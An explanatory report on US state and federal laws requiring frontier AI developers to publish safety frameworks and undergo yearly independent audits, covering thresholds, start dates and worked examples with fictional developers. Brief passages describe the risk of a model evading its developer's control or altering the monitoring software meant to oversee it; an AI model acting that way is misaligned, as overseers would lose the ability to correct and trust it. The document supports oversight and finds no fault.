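# Annual safety certification and mandatory audits for frontier AI models

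## What annual certification and mandatory audits are

Annual safety certification and mandatory audits are two legal tools for overseeing the companies that build the most capable AI systems. In a certification, a company officer or an outside auditor signs a statement that the company has met stated safety requirements. In a mandatory audit, the company must pay an independent auditor to examine whether it has met them. Both are based on a safety plan that the company writes for itself and reviews every year. On 6 July 2026, Illinois became the first US state to mandate such audits when Governor JB Pritzker signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, often called SB 315. The audits begin in 2028.

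### The terms the laws share

The US state laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose developer used more than 10^26 computing operations to train it. Training adjusts a model using a large body of data, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes. A machine performing a billion billion operations per second would need more than three years to reach the threshold. Illinois counts later rounds of training as well as the first, so developers cannot keep a model under the threshold by splitting the work into stages.

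Training produces the model weights, the numbers that determine how the model turns an input into an output. Anyone who steals a copy of the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so a safety plan under these laws has to cover weight security.

Catastrophic risk has a narrower meaning here than in ordinary speech. In Illinois it is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things in that incident:

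- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The definition excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, falls in the value of a company's shares, and harm that builds up across many incidents. A thousand separate thefts of $2 million each would therefore not qualify, even though they total $2 billion.

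The frontier AI framework is the developer's written safety plan for assessing, managing and mitigating catastrophic risk. It sets out, for instance, which capabilities would mark a model as dangerous and what the company will do about them before release. The law sets the topics the framework must cover and leaves most of the content to the company, but the company must follow the framework once it has published it.

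### Review, evaluation, audit and certification

The yearly audit in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill, would examine whether a company complied with its own framework. Testing a model is a different activity, with different experts and a different result. People use the word "audit" loosely, however, and CBS News's *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) described the bill as one under which the largest companies would submit their language models to audits.

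Suppose a fictional developer, Corvane, trains frontier models and earns enough for the Illinois law to cover it. In March 2028, Corvane's staff review its framework, as the law requires at least once a year. They decide that the company's test for dangerous biological knowledge is outdated and replace it. This is the developer's review, and no one outside the company has checked anything yet. The review produces a revised framework and, if the change is significant enough to count as a material modification, a justification published within 30 days.

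In May, Corvane prepares to release a new model. It gives outside biologists early access, and they spend three weeks trying to get the model to help them plan the production of a pathogen. This is an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. It produces a technical report about one model at one point in time. Illinois does not prescribe the test, but Corvane must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the extent to which outside evaluators took part, no later than the release.

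An auditing firm arrives in September. Its staff read Corvane's framework rather than question the model about pathogens. Under the framework, a safety committee must review test results before every release, so the auditors ask for the committee's minutes. The committee had met two days after the May release. In their report, the auditors find that Corvane substantially complied with the law, but they describe the late meeting as a material deviation, include Corvane's explanation and recommend a fix. The lead auditor signs the report. Corvane then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and Attorney General.

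In December Corvane's chief executive signs a certification, a one-page statement that the company followed its framework all year, apart from the late meeting. The certification adds no new evidence, but it means a named person vouches for the claim. The Illinois Act does not require a company officer to sign one. If Corvane issued one anyway, the Act's ban on materially false or misleading statements about compliance would apply, except to statements that were reasonable and made in good faith.

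These documents can support different conclusions without anyone having lied. The biologists might find nothing alarming in a model that Corvane released in breach of its own procedure. The auditor might find perfect compliance with a framework whose danger thresholds are far too lax, because a compliance audit does not evaluate whether the framework is good enough. The federal bill separates compliance from adequacy by reserving the word "assessment" for a judgement of adequacy.

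### Why outsiders cannot check for themselves

The company that built a frontier model holds most of the evidence about its safety, including the full test results, the records of who approved a release, and the arrangements for guarding the weights. Some of this has to stay private. A detailed account of how testers got a model to help with a pathogen could help someone make one, and a description of the company's security could help a thief. The Illinois General Assembly therefore let developers redact what they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. It also made incident reports, and developers' assessments of the risk from using their models internally, exempt from the state's freedom of information law. A visitor to Corvane's website would see the company's own summary of how it assessed its model.

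The company also has an incentive to report its test results favorably, because a bad result can delay a release and lose it money, and the people who write up the results are its employees. Vague commitments make favorable reporting easier. *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) points to published frameworks with commitments such as "we may also solicit external expert input", which no outsider could show the company had broken.

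An outside auditor reads the unredacted documents under confidentiality rules and reports a conclusion that the public can use without seeing the evidence. The law firm Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a shift from self-reported compliance to independent verification. California's AI policy working group had already recommended third-party audits. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, the group's final report called transparency and independent risk assessment essential "to align commercial incentives with public welfare".

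Advocates often compare these audits with audits of company accounts. The advocacy group Transparency Coalition argues in *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* that accounting firms stake their reputations on every set of books they sign, and it cites Arthur Andersen, which collapsed after approving Enron's accounts. The example also counts against the argument, since the prospect of ruin did not stop Andersen from signing.

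The comparison is also weak because financial auditors work from settled rules about what a correct set of accounts looks like, and AI assessors have nothing comparable. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) grants that outside assessment could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in wider expertise, but warns that it remains very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want them to measure, and that there is little agreement about the key risks. These problems mainly affect evaluations and judgements of adequacy. An auditor can already establish whether a committee met before a release, provided that the framework clearly promised the meeting.

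### The laws and bills

Two attempts to require audits, in California and New York, failed before Illinois succeeded. The main measures are these:

- California's SB 1047 would have required third-party audits of frontier developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.
- California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, obliges developers to publish safety frameworks, report major incidents and protect whistleblowers, as StateScoop reported, and contains no audit requirement.
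- New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, and its framework requirements, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), copy California's.
- Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, adds a yearly independent audit to a law otherwise close to the other two, and Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, identify it as the first such mandate in any state.
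- California's SB 813, signed in September 2026, sets up a voluntary scheme for independent verification organisations (IVOs), outside bodies that government licenses or recognises to assess AI developers or systems, as described in Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney’s Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*.
- California's AB 1405, signed the same day, creates a public registry of AI auditors and, from 2029, bars unregistered people from conducting the audits it covers, according to the bill digest at CalMatters.
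- Virginia's HB 797 directs a legislative commission to study a framework for IVOs and report by 1 November 2026, according to the policy tracker PRIA, and orders no audits.
- The federal FRONTIER Act, which six House members from both parties introduced on 23 July 2026, would require a yearly compliance audit of large developers and, for the very largest, continuing assessment by a licensed IVO, as set out in Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026).
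- The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary document that developers can sign to help show that they meet their duties under the EU's AI Act.

Sources disagree about how New York lost its audit requirement. Cooley says the original RAISE Act contained the requirement and the later amendments removed it, and the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights blames months of negotiation under heavy industry influence. MultiState says an amendment removed it earlier, before the final negotiations. New York State Assembly's *A. 11636* (2026), a bill introduced three weeks after the Illinois signing, would revive the idea by adding yearly verification by a third party. The verifier would also report where a framework is too unclear to check, which directly addresses the problem of vague promises.

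### Who supports mandatory audits and who opposes them

Anthropic and OpenAI, the two best-known frontier developers, support the audit laws. Both endorsed the Illinois bill. Gizmodo's *Newsom Signs AI Industry-Approved AI Regulation Bills Into Law in California* reported that both also backed California's SB 813 and AB 1405, though OpenAI did so only in the hours before the signing. A week later, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, supported the audit provisions of the FRONTIER Act. CBS News noted that this was the first time the company had backed a federal mandate for outside assessment of developers.

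Their stated reasons are general. OpenAI said that a new phase of AI capabilities demands new policy. Anthropic said that the world would benefit from a lawful and verifiable way for the industry to coordinate the pace of its releases. Such coordination would need outside checks, since each firm would otherwise have to take its rivals' word. A less generous explanation is that the endorsed laws require fairly little. SB 813 is voluntary, and the Illinois audit holds a company to a plan it wrote itself.

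Trade groups have mostly opposed the mandates. NetChoice, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress fought the Illinois bill. They argued that its audit requirement was premature because there were no certified auditors, auditing methods or agreed safety standards to audit against. The California Chamber of Commerce made the same case against an earlier draft of AB 1405. Citizen Portal reported that the Chamber's witness, Laura Bennett, told legislators at the hearing that listing auditors before anyone had set standards for them would lead to uneven audits and "breed distrust". The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes ferocious opposition from technology lobbyists and venture capitalists to the RAISE Act as a whole.

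The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights gives two reasons why it considers prematurity a weak objection to the audits. First, audits start about eighteen months after the signing, which leaves time to train auditors and write methods, and the mandate gives people a reason to do that work. Second, the audit only checks compliance with the developer's own framework, so it does not have to wait for experts to agree on what counts as safe enough. The second reason is stronger, because time alone does not produce standards, and the Illinois Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" without naming any for AI. The Center itself asks the state agency to issue guidance on what an adequate audit would be. The trade groups have therefore identified a real gap, but it is at least as much a reason to write the standards quickly as to drop the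 audit.

The Trump administration strongly opposes any state law that regulates AI developers, Levi and colleagues write. That objection would apply equally to an Illinois law without an audit requirement. The law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) describes the administration's efforts to promote comprehensive federal legislation in place of a patchwork of state laws. Pritzker responded at the signing, the Daily Herald reported, that Congress and the president should pass similar legislation but had been unwilling because many of them were captive to interests that profit from having no rules.

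The FRONTIER Act gives each side part of what it wants. The office of its lead sponsor, California Republican Rep. Jay Obernolte, presents it as a uniform national standard that would prevent a patchwork of state laws. The bill would keep the yearly audit and add the IVO assessments. It would also bar states from imposing their own new audit duties for catastrophic risk. The office of Rep. Lori Trahan, the bill's lead Democrat, names the Illinois law among the statutes this clause targets.

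## Working out who is covered and when audits begin

Illinois requires audits of companies that meet two conditions. The company must have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and it and its affiliates must have had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year. Accountants already produce the revenue figure. The compute figure is harder to get because it covers every round of a model's training and developers usually keep it private.

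### Counting the operations

Engineers estimate training compute by multiplying the number of parameters (weights) in the model by the number of tokens (fragments of words) in the training data, and then by 6. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. Reading a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about 4 more operations.

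Take a model with 250 billion active parameters and 60 trillion tokens of training data:

6 × (2.5 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 9 × 10^25

This is 10% below the threshold. The active parameters are the ones the model uses for any one token. Many large models send each token through only part of the network, so this one might have 2 trillion parameters in total. Someone who multiplied by the total would get 7.2 × 10^26 and wrongly conclude that the model was far above the threshold.

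The developer then improves the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. If this takes another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total rises to 1.1 × 10^26 and the model becomes a frontier model, because the Illinois General Assembly included later training in the total.

A developer might still argue that generating the attempts is use of the model, not training, and so should not count toward the total. Generating an attempt takes about 2 operations per parameter per token, and training on it takes another 6, so 2 × 10^25 operations covers about 10 trillion tokens of attempts. In this example, the total would be over the threshold even without the generation, because the training steps alone bring it to 1.05 × 10^26. But if the original run had taken 8.2 × 10^25 operations, the total would be over the threshold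 with generation included (1.02 × 10^26) and under it without (9.7 × 10^25). Counting the generation seems the better reading, since the definition refers to computing for reinforcement learning as a whole.

It is harder to tell whether a company that lightly retrains someone else's frontier model is covered. The definition of a frontier model includes the computing power used for both the original training run and later changes, so the retrained model would exceed the threshold. But a frontier developer is defined as a person who trains a model using that much computing power, and this company used only a little, so it is probably not covered.

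Compute is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer can train a small model to imitate a large one, giving it some of the same abilities with a fraction of the compute. Training a model with 30 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes 5.4 × 10^24 operations, about a twentieth of the threshold. If the same company built both models, the Act covers the company, but the required framework only has to deal with the large model. The Act may not apply at all to a small model built by another company. The definition also doesn't count the compute used to run a finished model, although many models give better answers when they work on a problem for longer.

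A model trained past the threshold counts as a frontier model even if its developer never releases it and uses it only inside the company.

### Measuring the company

The Illinois revenue test counts all the revenue of the developer and of any company that controls it, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it. The revenue does not have to come from AI, so a bank or carmaker that trained one frontier model would qualify in its first year. Under the Act, developers below the revenue threshold must still publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, but they do not need a framework or an audit.

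SB 1047, the vetoed California bill, applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train, regardless of the company's size. The bill based this training cost on the average market price of cloud computing when training began. It also covered fine-tuned versions of these models if the fine-tuning took at least 3 × 10^25 operations and cost more than $10 million.

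A cost test exempts larger training runs as computing gets cheaper. Suppose a chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second and rents for $2 an hour. Training the model with 1.1 × 10^26 operations then takes about 76 million chip-hours and costs about $153 million, so SB 1047 would have covered the model. On a later chip that sustains 10^15 operations a second and rents for $3 an hour, the same training costs about $92 million, so the bill would not have covered it.

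The FRONTIER Act, a federal bill now numbered H.R. 9925 according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, uses both revenue and spending to sort companies that have trained a frontier model into two tiers. The U.S. House of Representatives text prints the compute threshold as "10×26", apparently a slip for 10^26. A large frontier developer has had more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the preceding 36 months. For a very large frontier developer, the thresholds are $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. Spending includes training, security and evaluation, and affiliates count here too. Only very large developers must undergo the IVO assessments in addition to the yearly audit.

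The tests sort companies quite differently. Each of the fictional developers below has trained one model, using 1.1 × 10^26 operations at a cost of $150 million.

| Developer | SB 1047 | Illinois | FRONTIER Act |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Retail group: $20 billion revenue a year, $300 million AI spending over three years | Covered | Covered | Not covered by the audit |
| New laboratory: $30 million revenue a year, $2 billion AI spending over three years | Covered | Not covered by the audit | Large |
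| Laboratory with no product: no revenue, $3 billion AI spending over three years | Covered | Not covered by the audit | Not covered by the audit |
| Established developer: $10 billion revenue a year, $40 billion AI spending over three years | Covered | Covered | Very large |

The most worrying omission is the laboratory with no product. A thief could still steal its model's weights, and the developer could still lose control of the model during internal use, even though there are no customers who could misuse it. The federal bill's spending test would cover this company if the bill did not also require $50 million in revenue.

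Government bodies appear to fall outside the Illinois Act because its definition of a person ends with "any other nongovernmental organization". A developer's location matters less. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), developers will offer their most advanced models nationwide, including in California, New York and Illinois, so the three states' laws together work as a national standard in practice.

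Only legislators can change the Illinois thresholds, though the state's emergency management agency may recommend changes in the annual report it must produce from 1 January 2029. Under the FRONTIER Act, an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would review the federal thresholds at least every two years, but could only raise them. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) describes the aim as covering developers whose activities present catastrophic risk. Raising the thresholds would serve that aim by letting the government release companies whose models have become ordinary, but if better training methods produced models with dangerous abilities using 5 × 10^25 operations, Congress would have to pass another law to cover their developers.

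### The start dates

Lawmakers have proposed start dates for audits as early as 2026 and as late as 2030.

| Measure | Start of the audit duty | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 1047, committee version (California, 2024) | 2028 | Later version replaced it |
| SB 1047, final bill | 2026 | Vetoed |
| SB 53, July 2025 version (California) | 2030 | Legislators dropped the audit clause before passage |
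| RAISE Act (New York) | None in the final law | Legislators removed an early audit clause |
| SB 315 (Illinois) | 1 January 2028, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, if later | Signed July 2026 |
| S10373/A11636 (New York) | Would add yearly outside verification to the RAISE Act | Introduced in 2026 |
| FRONTIER Act (federal) | One year after enactment, or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, if later | Introduced July 2026 and sent to committee |

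If the New York bill does not pass by the end of 2026, when the legislature's two-year session ends, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Neither the Illinois Act nor the FRONTIER Act contains a reason for its date. Levi and colleagues read the Illinois delay as time for developers to build compliance programs and coordinate them with those they run for California and New York. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights thinks auditors need the time too. The FRONTIER Act's one-year delay is easier to explain, because the Under Secretary would have 180 days to write minimum requirements for frameworks, leaving developers about six months to meet them before the framework and audit duties began.

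A later date gives auditors more time to prepare but exempts every model that companies build in the meantime. The 2030 date in SB 53 would have left more than four years between the signing and the first audit, while Illinois settled on about 18 months.

According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), the Illinois bill began in January 2025 as "BUSINESS-TECH", a title typical of Illinois placeholder bills, and stalled that April. Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed the first of four floor amendments on 11 May 2026. The Senate adopted all four and passed the bill by 52 votes to 5 on 21 May, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 on 27 May. Its chief House sponsor, Daniel Didech, had his own bill that included third-party audits of large developers, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*.

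### One developer's calendar

Pellam, another fictional developer, has already trained a frontier model. Its revenue is $420 million in 2027 and $610 million in 2028.

Pellam's 2028 revenue passes $500 million in the autumn, but Illinois determines coverage by revenue in the preceding calendar year, and Pellam's 2027 revenue was too low. Pellam therefore qualifies as a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, when 2028 becomes the preceding year. Its audit duty starts ninety days later, on 1 April 2029.

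Pellam needs a published framework on 1 January 2029, the day it qualifies, because the 90 days apply only to the audit. Its accountants may not have closed the books for 2028 by then. A company near the threshold would be wise to write its framework in the autumn rather than wait for the final figure.

A developer that first passed the revenue line in 2027 would qualify on 1 January 2028, and the audit duty would apply to it 90 days later, from 31 March. Developers that were already over the line in 2026, including the largest, qualify when the Act takes effect in January 2027. Their 90 days end long before the audit duty begins on 1 January 2028, so it applies to them from that date.

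The wait can also begin when training starts. A company with enough revenue that begins training its first frontier model on 1 June 2028 would seem to qualify that day, because the definition includes anyone who "initiates the training" of one. Its audit duty would start on 30 August 2028.

The federal audit duty would often begin sooner, because the FRONTIER Act applies its coverage test on the first day of every month. Suppose Congress enacted the bill on 1 July 2027, and Pellam's AI spending over the preceding 36 months passed $1 billion in March 2028, with its revenue already well over $50 million. Pellam would qualify on 1 April 2028. Ninety days later is 30 June, but audits could not start until a year after enactment, so its audit duty would begin on 1 July 2028, nine months before the Illinois date.

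### What a first Illinois audit could cover

Under both the signed Act and the version the Senate passed, large developers must start following a published framework on 1 January 2028, the same day the audit duty starts. An auditor who began work that week could check that the framework existed and covered the topics on the statutory list, but would have almost no records showing whether staff had followed it.

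The rest of the record would be longer. The audit covers the whole section of the Act that contains the framework duty, and several other duties in that section have no 2028 date. They appear to apply from 1 January 2027, when the Act takes effect:

- publishing a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model;
- sending the state a summary of risk assessments for models in internal use, normally every three months;
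- making no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk.

Davis Wright Tremaine divides the dates differently, listing the disclosure and whistleblower duties as starting in 2027 and the framework and audit duties as starting in 2028. The two accounts largely agree. During 2027, a large developer's transparency report must summarize the risk assessments it carried out under its framework, even though Illinois does not require it to have a framework until 2028. Most large developers will still have assessments to summarize, because California's law already requires large developers to have frameworks.

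The Act does not set the period an audit must cover or a date by which the auditor must finish. It requires the developer to "annually retain" a third party, and its only deadline is that the developer must publish within 30 days of receiving the report. A developer could sign a contract in January 2028 and receive a thin report in March. It could also ask the auditor to come late in the year, as Corvane did in the example above, and get a report on most of a year's conduct. It might argue that signing a contract in December 2028 satisfies the duty for that year, and the public would then see nothing until well into 2029.

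Waiting would often produce a better audit, because the auditor would see several releases and at least part of a framework review. But the text lets the company being audited decide whether to wait. The state could easily fix this by issuing guidance that sets a first audit period, such as calendar year 2028, and a date for the report.

The FRONTIER Act has the same weakness. Its framework duty and its compliance audit would begin on the same day, one year after enactment, and the bill sets no deadline for completing the audit.

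### The voluntary auditors of 2026

Six companies have promised to hire auditors a year before Illinois requires it. On 29 September 2026, the White House unveiled an executive order and an accord with the industry. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reported that Vice President JD Vance presented them as evidence that the administration would rather work with AI companies than regulate them. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

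It had no dates at first. On 3 December the administration's AI task force met the signatories, which are SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic, and they agreed on several. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists them:

| What each company promised | By when |
| --- | --- |
| An in-house team that watches over model safety | End of December 2026 |
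| An auditor from outside the company | End of December 2026 |
| A public plan and schedule for technical safety controls | End of December 2026 |
| Minimum company standards for those controls | End of January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent board members (a goal, not a firm promise) | End of January 2027 |

The companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the deadline for settling their internal standards for the controls, so an auditor who started promptly would have little to measure the controls against. The auditor could spend that month criticizing the draft standards, but the commitments do not require this.

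The auditor's task is also vague. The White House statement, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety". Monitoring a model's behavior is closer to evaluation than to checking whether a company followed its own rules. The quoted sentence includes no test of the auditor's independence, no standard for the work and no commitment to publish the result. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes a description of the accord as nonbinding.

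The accord applies to the companies that signed it, whatever their compute or revenue. Nvidia signed, though it is best known for selling chips. Microsoft and Amazon did not, and neither did any small laboratory. The pledge could still be useful, because by the end of 2026 outsiders will be able to ask six companies whom they hired and for what, and the auditors will gain experience before the Illinois duty begins. But an audit under the accord will satisfy the Illinois duty in 2028 only if it also meets the Act's requirements.

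### Federal rules in place of state rules

The Illinois Act lets a developer follow federal rules instead of the state's if the federal rules meet the Act's conditions. The state's emergency management agency, in consultation with the Attorney General, must designate federal laws, regulations or guidance documents that qualify. Their requirements for reporting critical safety incidents must be substantially equivalent to the state's or stricter, though the reports need not go to Illinois. The federal rules must also aim to assess, detect or mitigate catastrophic risk in a substantially equivalent way. Finally, they must require independent third-party audits of the developer's risk assessments and incident reporting, on terms at least substantially equivalent to the state's.

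A developer that wants to use this route declares its intent to the agency. From then on, meeting the federal standard counts as complying with the Illinois Act, and Illinois can punish a breach of the federal standard as a violation of the Act. The developer can later withdraw the declaration and return to the state's rules.

The White House accord could not qualify because it imposes no requirements. The FRONTIER Act is a closer match but may not qualify either. Its compliance audit checks whether a developer followed its own framework, which must describe how the developer identifies and responds to incidents. It is debatable whether that amounts to an audit of incident reporting.

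If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act, the question would hardly matter, because the act would override the Illinois requirements. It would bar states from adopting or enforcing laws that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, or incident reporting. States could still apply general laws that do not target AI developers, regulate how businesses and individuals use AI, protect minors, and set rules for their own purchases.

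The word "new" could lead to litigation. A state could argue that an obligation already in law when Congress acted is not new. The ban on enforcing such laws, as well as adopting them, counts against this argument, as does the statement from Rep. Trahan's office that the clause targets the Illinois law.

The patchwork of state rules that the bill's supporters want to avoid is so far fairly small for frontier models. Davis Wright Tremaine describes the California, New York and Illinois laws as substantially harmonized, and Illinois differs from the others mainly in requiring an audit. The supporters' argument would be stronger if more states passed audit laws with different standards, because one developer might then need several audits of the same conduct.

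Americans for Responsible Innovation objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill would override state laws immediately, while the federal market for outside assessment would take years to set up. The objection is strongest for the IVO assessments of very large developers, because these would begin a year after the Under Secretary first licensed an IVO with room for a client, and the bill sets a deadline for writing the licensing rules but none for granting a license. The wait for the compliance audit is limited to one year, at least for developers that already qualify. If the bill became law in July 2027, federal audits would start in July 2028, six months after the Illinois date. During the year after enactment, however, no state could enforce its own framework requirement, and the federal one would not yet apply.

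Preemption would also cover more entities than the federal duties do. The clause protects any entity that builds or owns an AI model, whatever its size, while the federal audit applies only to developers above the revenue and spending thresholds. The retail group in the table above would have to undergo an audit in Illinois today, but the FRONTIER Act would not require one and would prevent any state from doing so.

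The FRONTIER Act's override would have no end date either, though it is confined to three subject areas. The bill grew out of the *Great American AI Act*, a draft that Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the draft's preemption clause would have lasted three years. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged that its sweeping preemption still made it harmful on balance. Congress could remove most of the timing problem by letting states enforce their audit laws until the federal audits begin, and it could close the gap in coverage by limiting preemption to companies that the federal audit reaches.

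## Writing and reviewing the yearly safety plan

Illinois auditors will measure each large developer against a framework that the developer wrote, so the audit can only be as demanding as the framework. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten subjects, but the Act sets no minimum quality for any approach. The list comes word for word from the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the part of SB 53 that deals with frameworks. Large developers have had to follow that section since January 2026.

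### The ten subjects

Most of a framework depends on its thresholds, the levels of ability at which the company thinks a model could pose a catastrophic risk. A usable entry states the ability, the test for it and the result that counts as reaching the threshold. The fictional developer Corvane, for example, might set a threshold at a model that helps people without laboratory training plan the production of a known pathogen clearly more often than a search engine does. The AI Downside's *AI Safety Frameworks* (2026), a post on a blog critical of the industry, covers three existing frameworks, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. In all three, the company sets thresholds for dangerous abilities, mainly involving biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of human control, and says it will withhold or restrict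 a model that reaches them.

Mitigations are the measures the company takes once a model crosses a threshold, such as training it to refuse certain requests, filtering its answers or limiting who can use it. The entry should match measures to thresholds and include a way to check whether they work. If Corvane writes only that it filters dangerous answers, an auditor can confirm only that a filter exists. A testable entry would require the filter to block at least 99% of a fixed set of 2,000 dangerous requests. The auditor could then ask for the test log, and more than 20 failures would be a breach.

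The framework must also describe how the company reviews its test results and mitigations when it decides whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. The entry should specify who decides, what they must have read, and what happens if they disagree. In the earlier example, Corvane's committee met two days after a release, and the auditor could call this a deviation only because the framework required the committee to meet before the release.

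The useful details about outside assessment are which version of the model the assessors receive, whether they can test it with its safeguards switched off, how long they have, and whether they can publish their findings. Illinois does not require developers to use outside assessors, and a company could apparently satisfy this item by writing that it invites them when it sees a need.

The security item covers only unreleased model weights, so it does not apply to weights a company has published. A good entry specifies the kind of attacker the defenses should withstand, from a dishonest employee to a foreign intelligence service, and how often the defenses are tested. The company can redact technical details from the public version, but it must keep the full text for five years and, as far as secrecy allows, describe what kind of information it removed and why.

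The incident response entry should state who is on call, who can switch a model off, and how staff preserve the logs. Corvane would do well to set a lower threshold for responding than the legal one. In Illinois, a theft of model weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury, and by then a response plan would be of little use.

Three of the ten subjects concern governance: the internal practices that make staff follow the framework, how the company updates it, and the company's use of national, international and industry standards. For internal practices, Corvane could name a senior manager who can stop a release. For standards, National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026) suggests aligning the framework with NIST AI 600-1, a US government guide to the risks of generative AI, or ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organization.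 Naming a standard helps an auditor only if the company also specifies which parts it follows.

The last subject is internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the systems meant to oversee it. Developers use their own models to write software and run experiments, sometimes before anyone outside the company has access. A usable entry lists which systems the model may access and who reads its activity logs. Corvane, for instance, might require a person to approve any change a model makes to the company's monitoring software.

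### Describing an approach and meeting a standard

A company complies with this part of the Illinois Act if it accurately describes its security and provides what it described, even if that security is poor. Poor security would have violated the California Legislature's vetoed *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047, 2024), which required a developer to have reasonable protections against theft and misuse, including by sophisticated and well-funded attackers, before it started training a model. The developer would also have had to take reasonable care not to produce a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. Its written plan, called a safety and security protocol, would have had to contain procedures that met this duty if staff followed them.

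| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 and Illinois | FRONTIER Act (proposed) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model safety | Take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risk | Describe thresholds and mitigations | Describe them and meet federal minimum requirements for frameworks |
| Security | Provide reasonable protections | Describe practices for unreleased weights | Describe practices and meet the federal minimum |
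| Shutdown | Be able to shut the model down promptly | No specific duty | No specific duty |
| Clarity of the plan | Specific enough for a third party to check | No rule | No rule in the bill, though regulations could add one |
| When the plan is due | Before training begins | When the framework duty applies to the company | One year after enactment or 90 days after qualifying, whichever is later |

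A company's precise promise would often be easier to audit than a broad legal standard such as reasonable care. People can disagree about what care is reasonable, and under SB 1047 a court might have had to settle the question after an accident.

The U.S. House of Representatives bill takes a middle course. Its list of framework subjects is close to the Illinois one, except that it treats internal use as part of the decision whether to use a model rather than as a separate subject. The main difference is the federal minimum requirements, which would have to cover every subject and which the Under Secretary would review at least once a year. The bill doesn't set how demanding these requirements must be, so they could be real standards, such as a list of attackers that every company must be able to keep out, or little more than instructions on what to describe.

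### Making a vague promise checkable

Under SB 1047, but not the later laws, a developer had to state its requirements "in an objective manner" and in enough detail for a third party to tell easily whether staff had followed them.

Imagine that Corvane's draft framework includes the sentence "We test models before release." If the company ran one test on each model, however trivial, an auditor would have to accept that it had kept its promise. Corvane could replace the sentence with this:

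> Before any customer can use a new frontier model, the head of biosecurity testing runs the trial in Annex B on the exact version that Corvane plans to release. If people using the model complete the task at least 10 percentage points more often than people using only a search engine, Corvane does not release the model until the safety committee approves further safeguards in writing. The head of testing sends the signed results to the committee at least ten business days before release. Corvane keeps the results, the model's version number and the committee's minutes for five years.

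| Element | New wording | How an auditor checks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Owner | Head of biosecurity testing | Looks for that person's signature on the results |
| Threshold | A gap of 10 percentage points | Recalculates the gap from the trial data |
| Deadline | Ten business days before release | Compares the date of the results with the release date |
| Record | Results, version number and minutes | Asks for all three for every release |

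Corvane might keep training a model after the trial and release something more capable than what it tested. With version numbers on record, the auditor would notice that the tested and released versions did not match.

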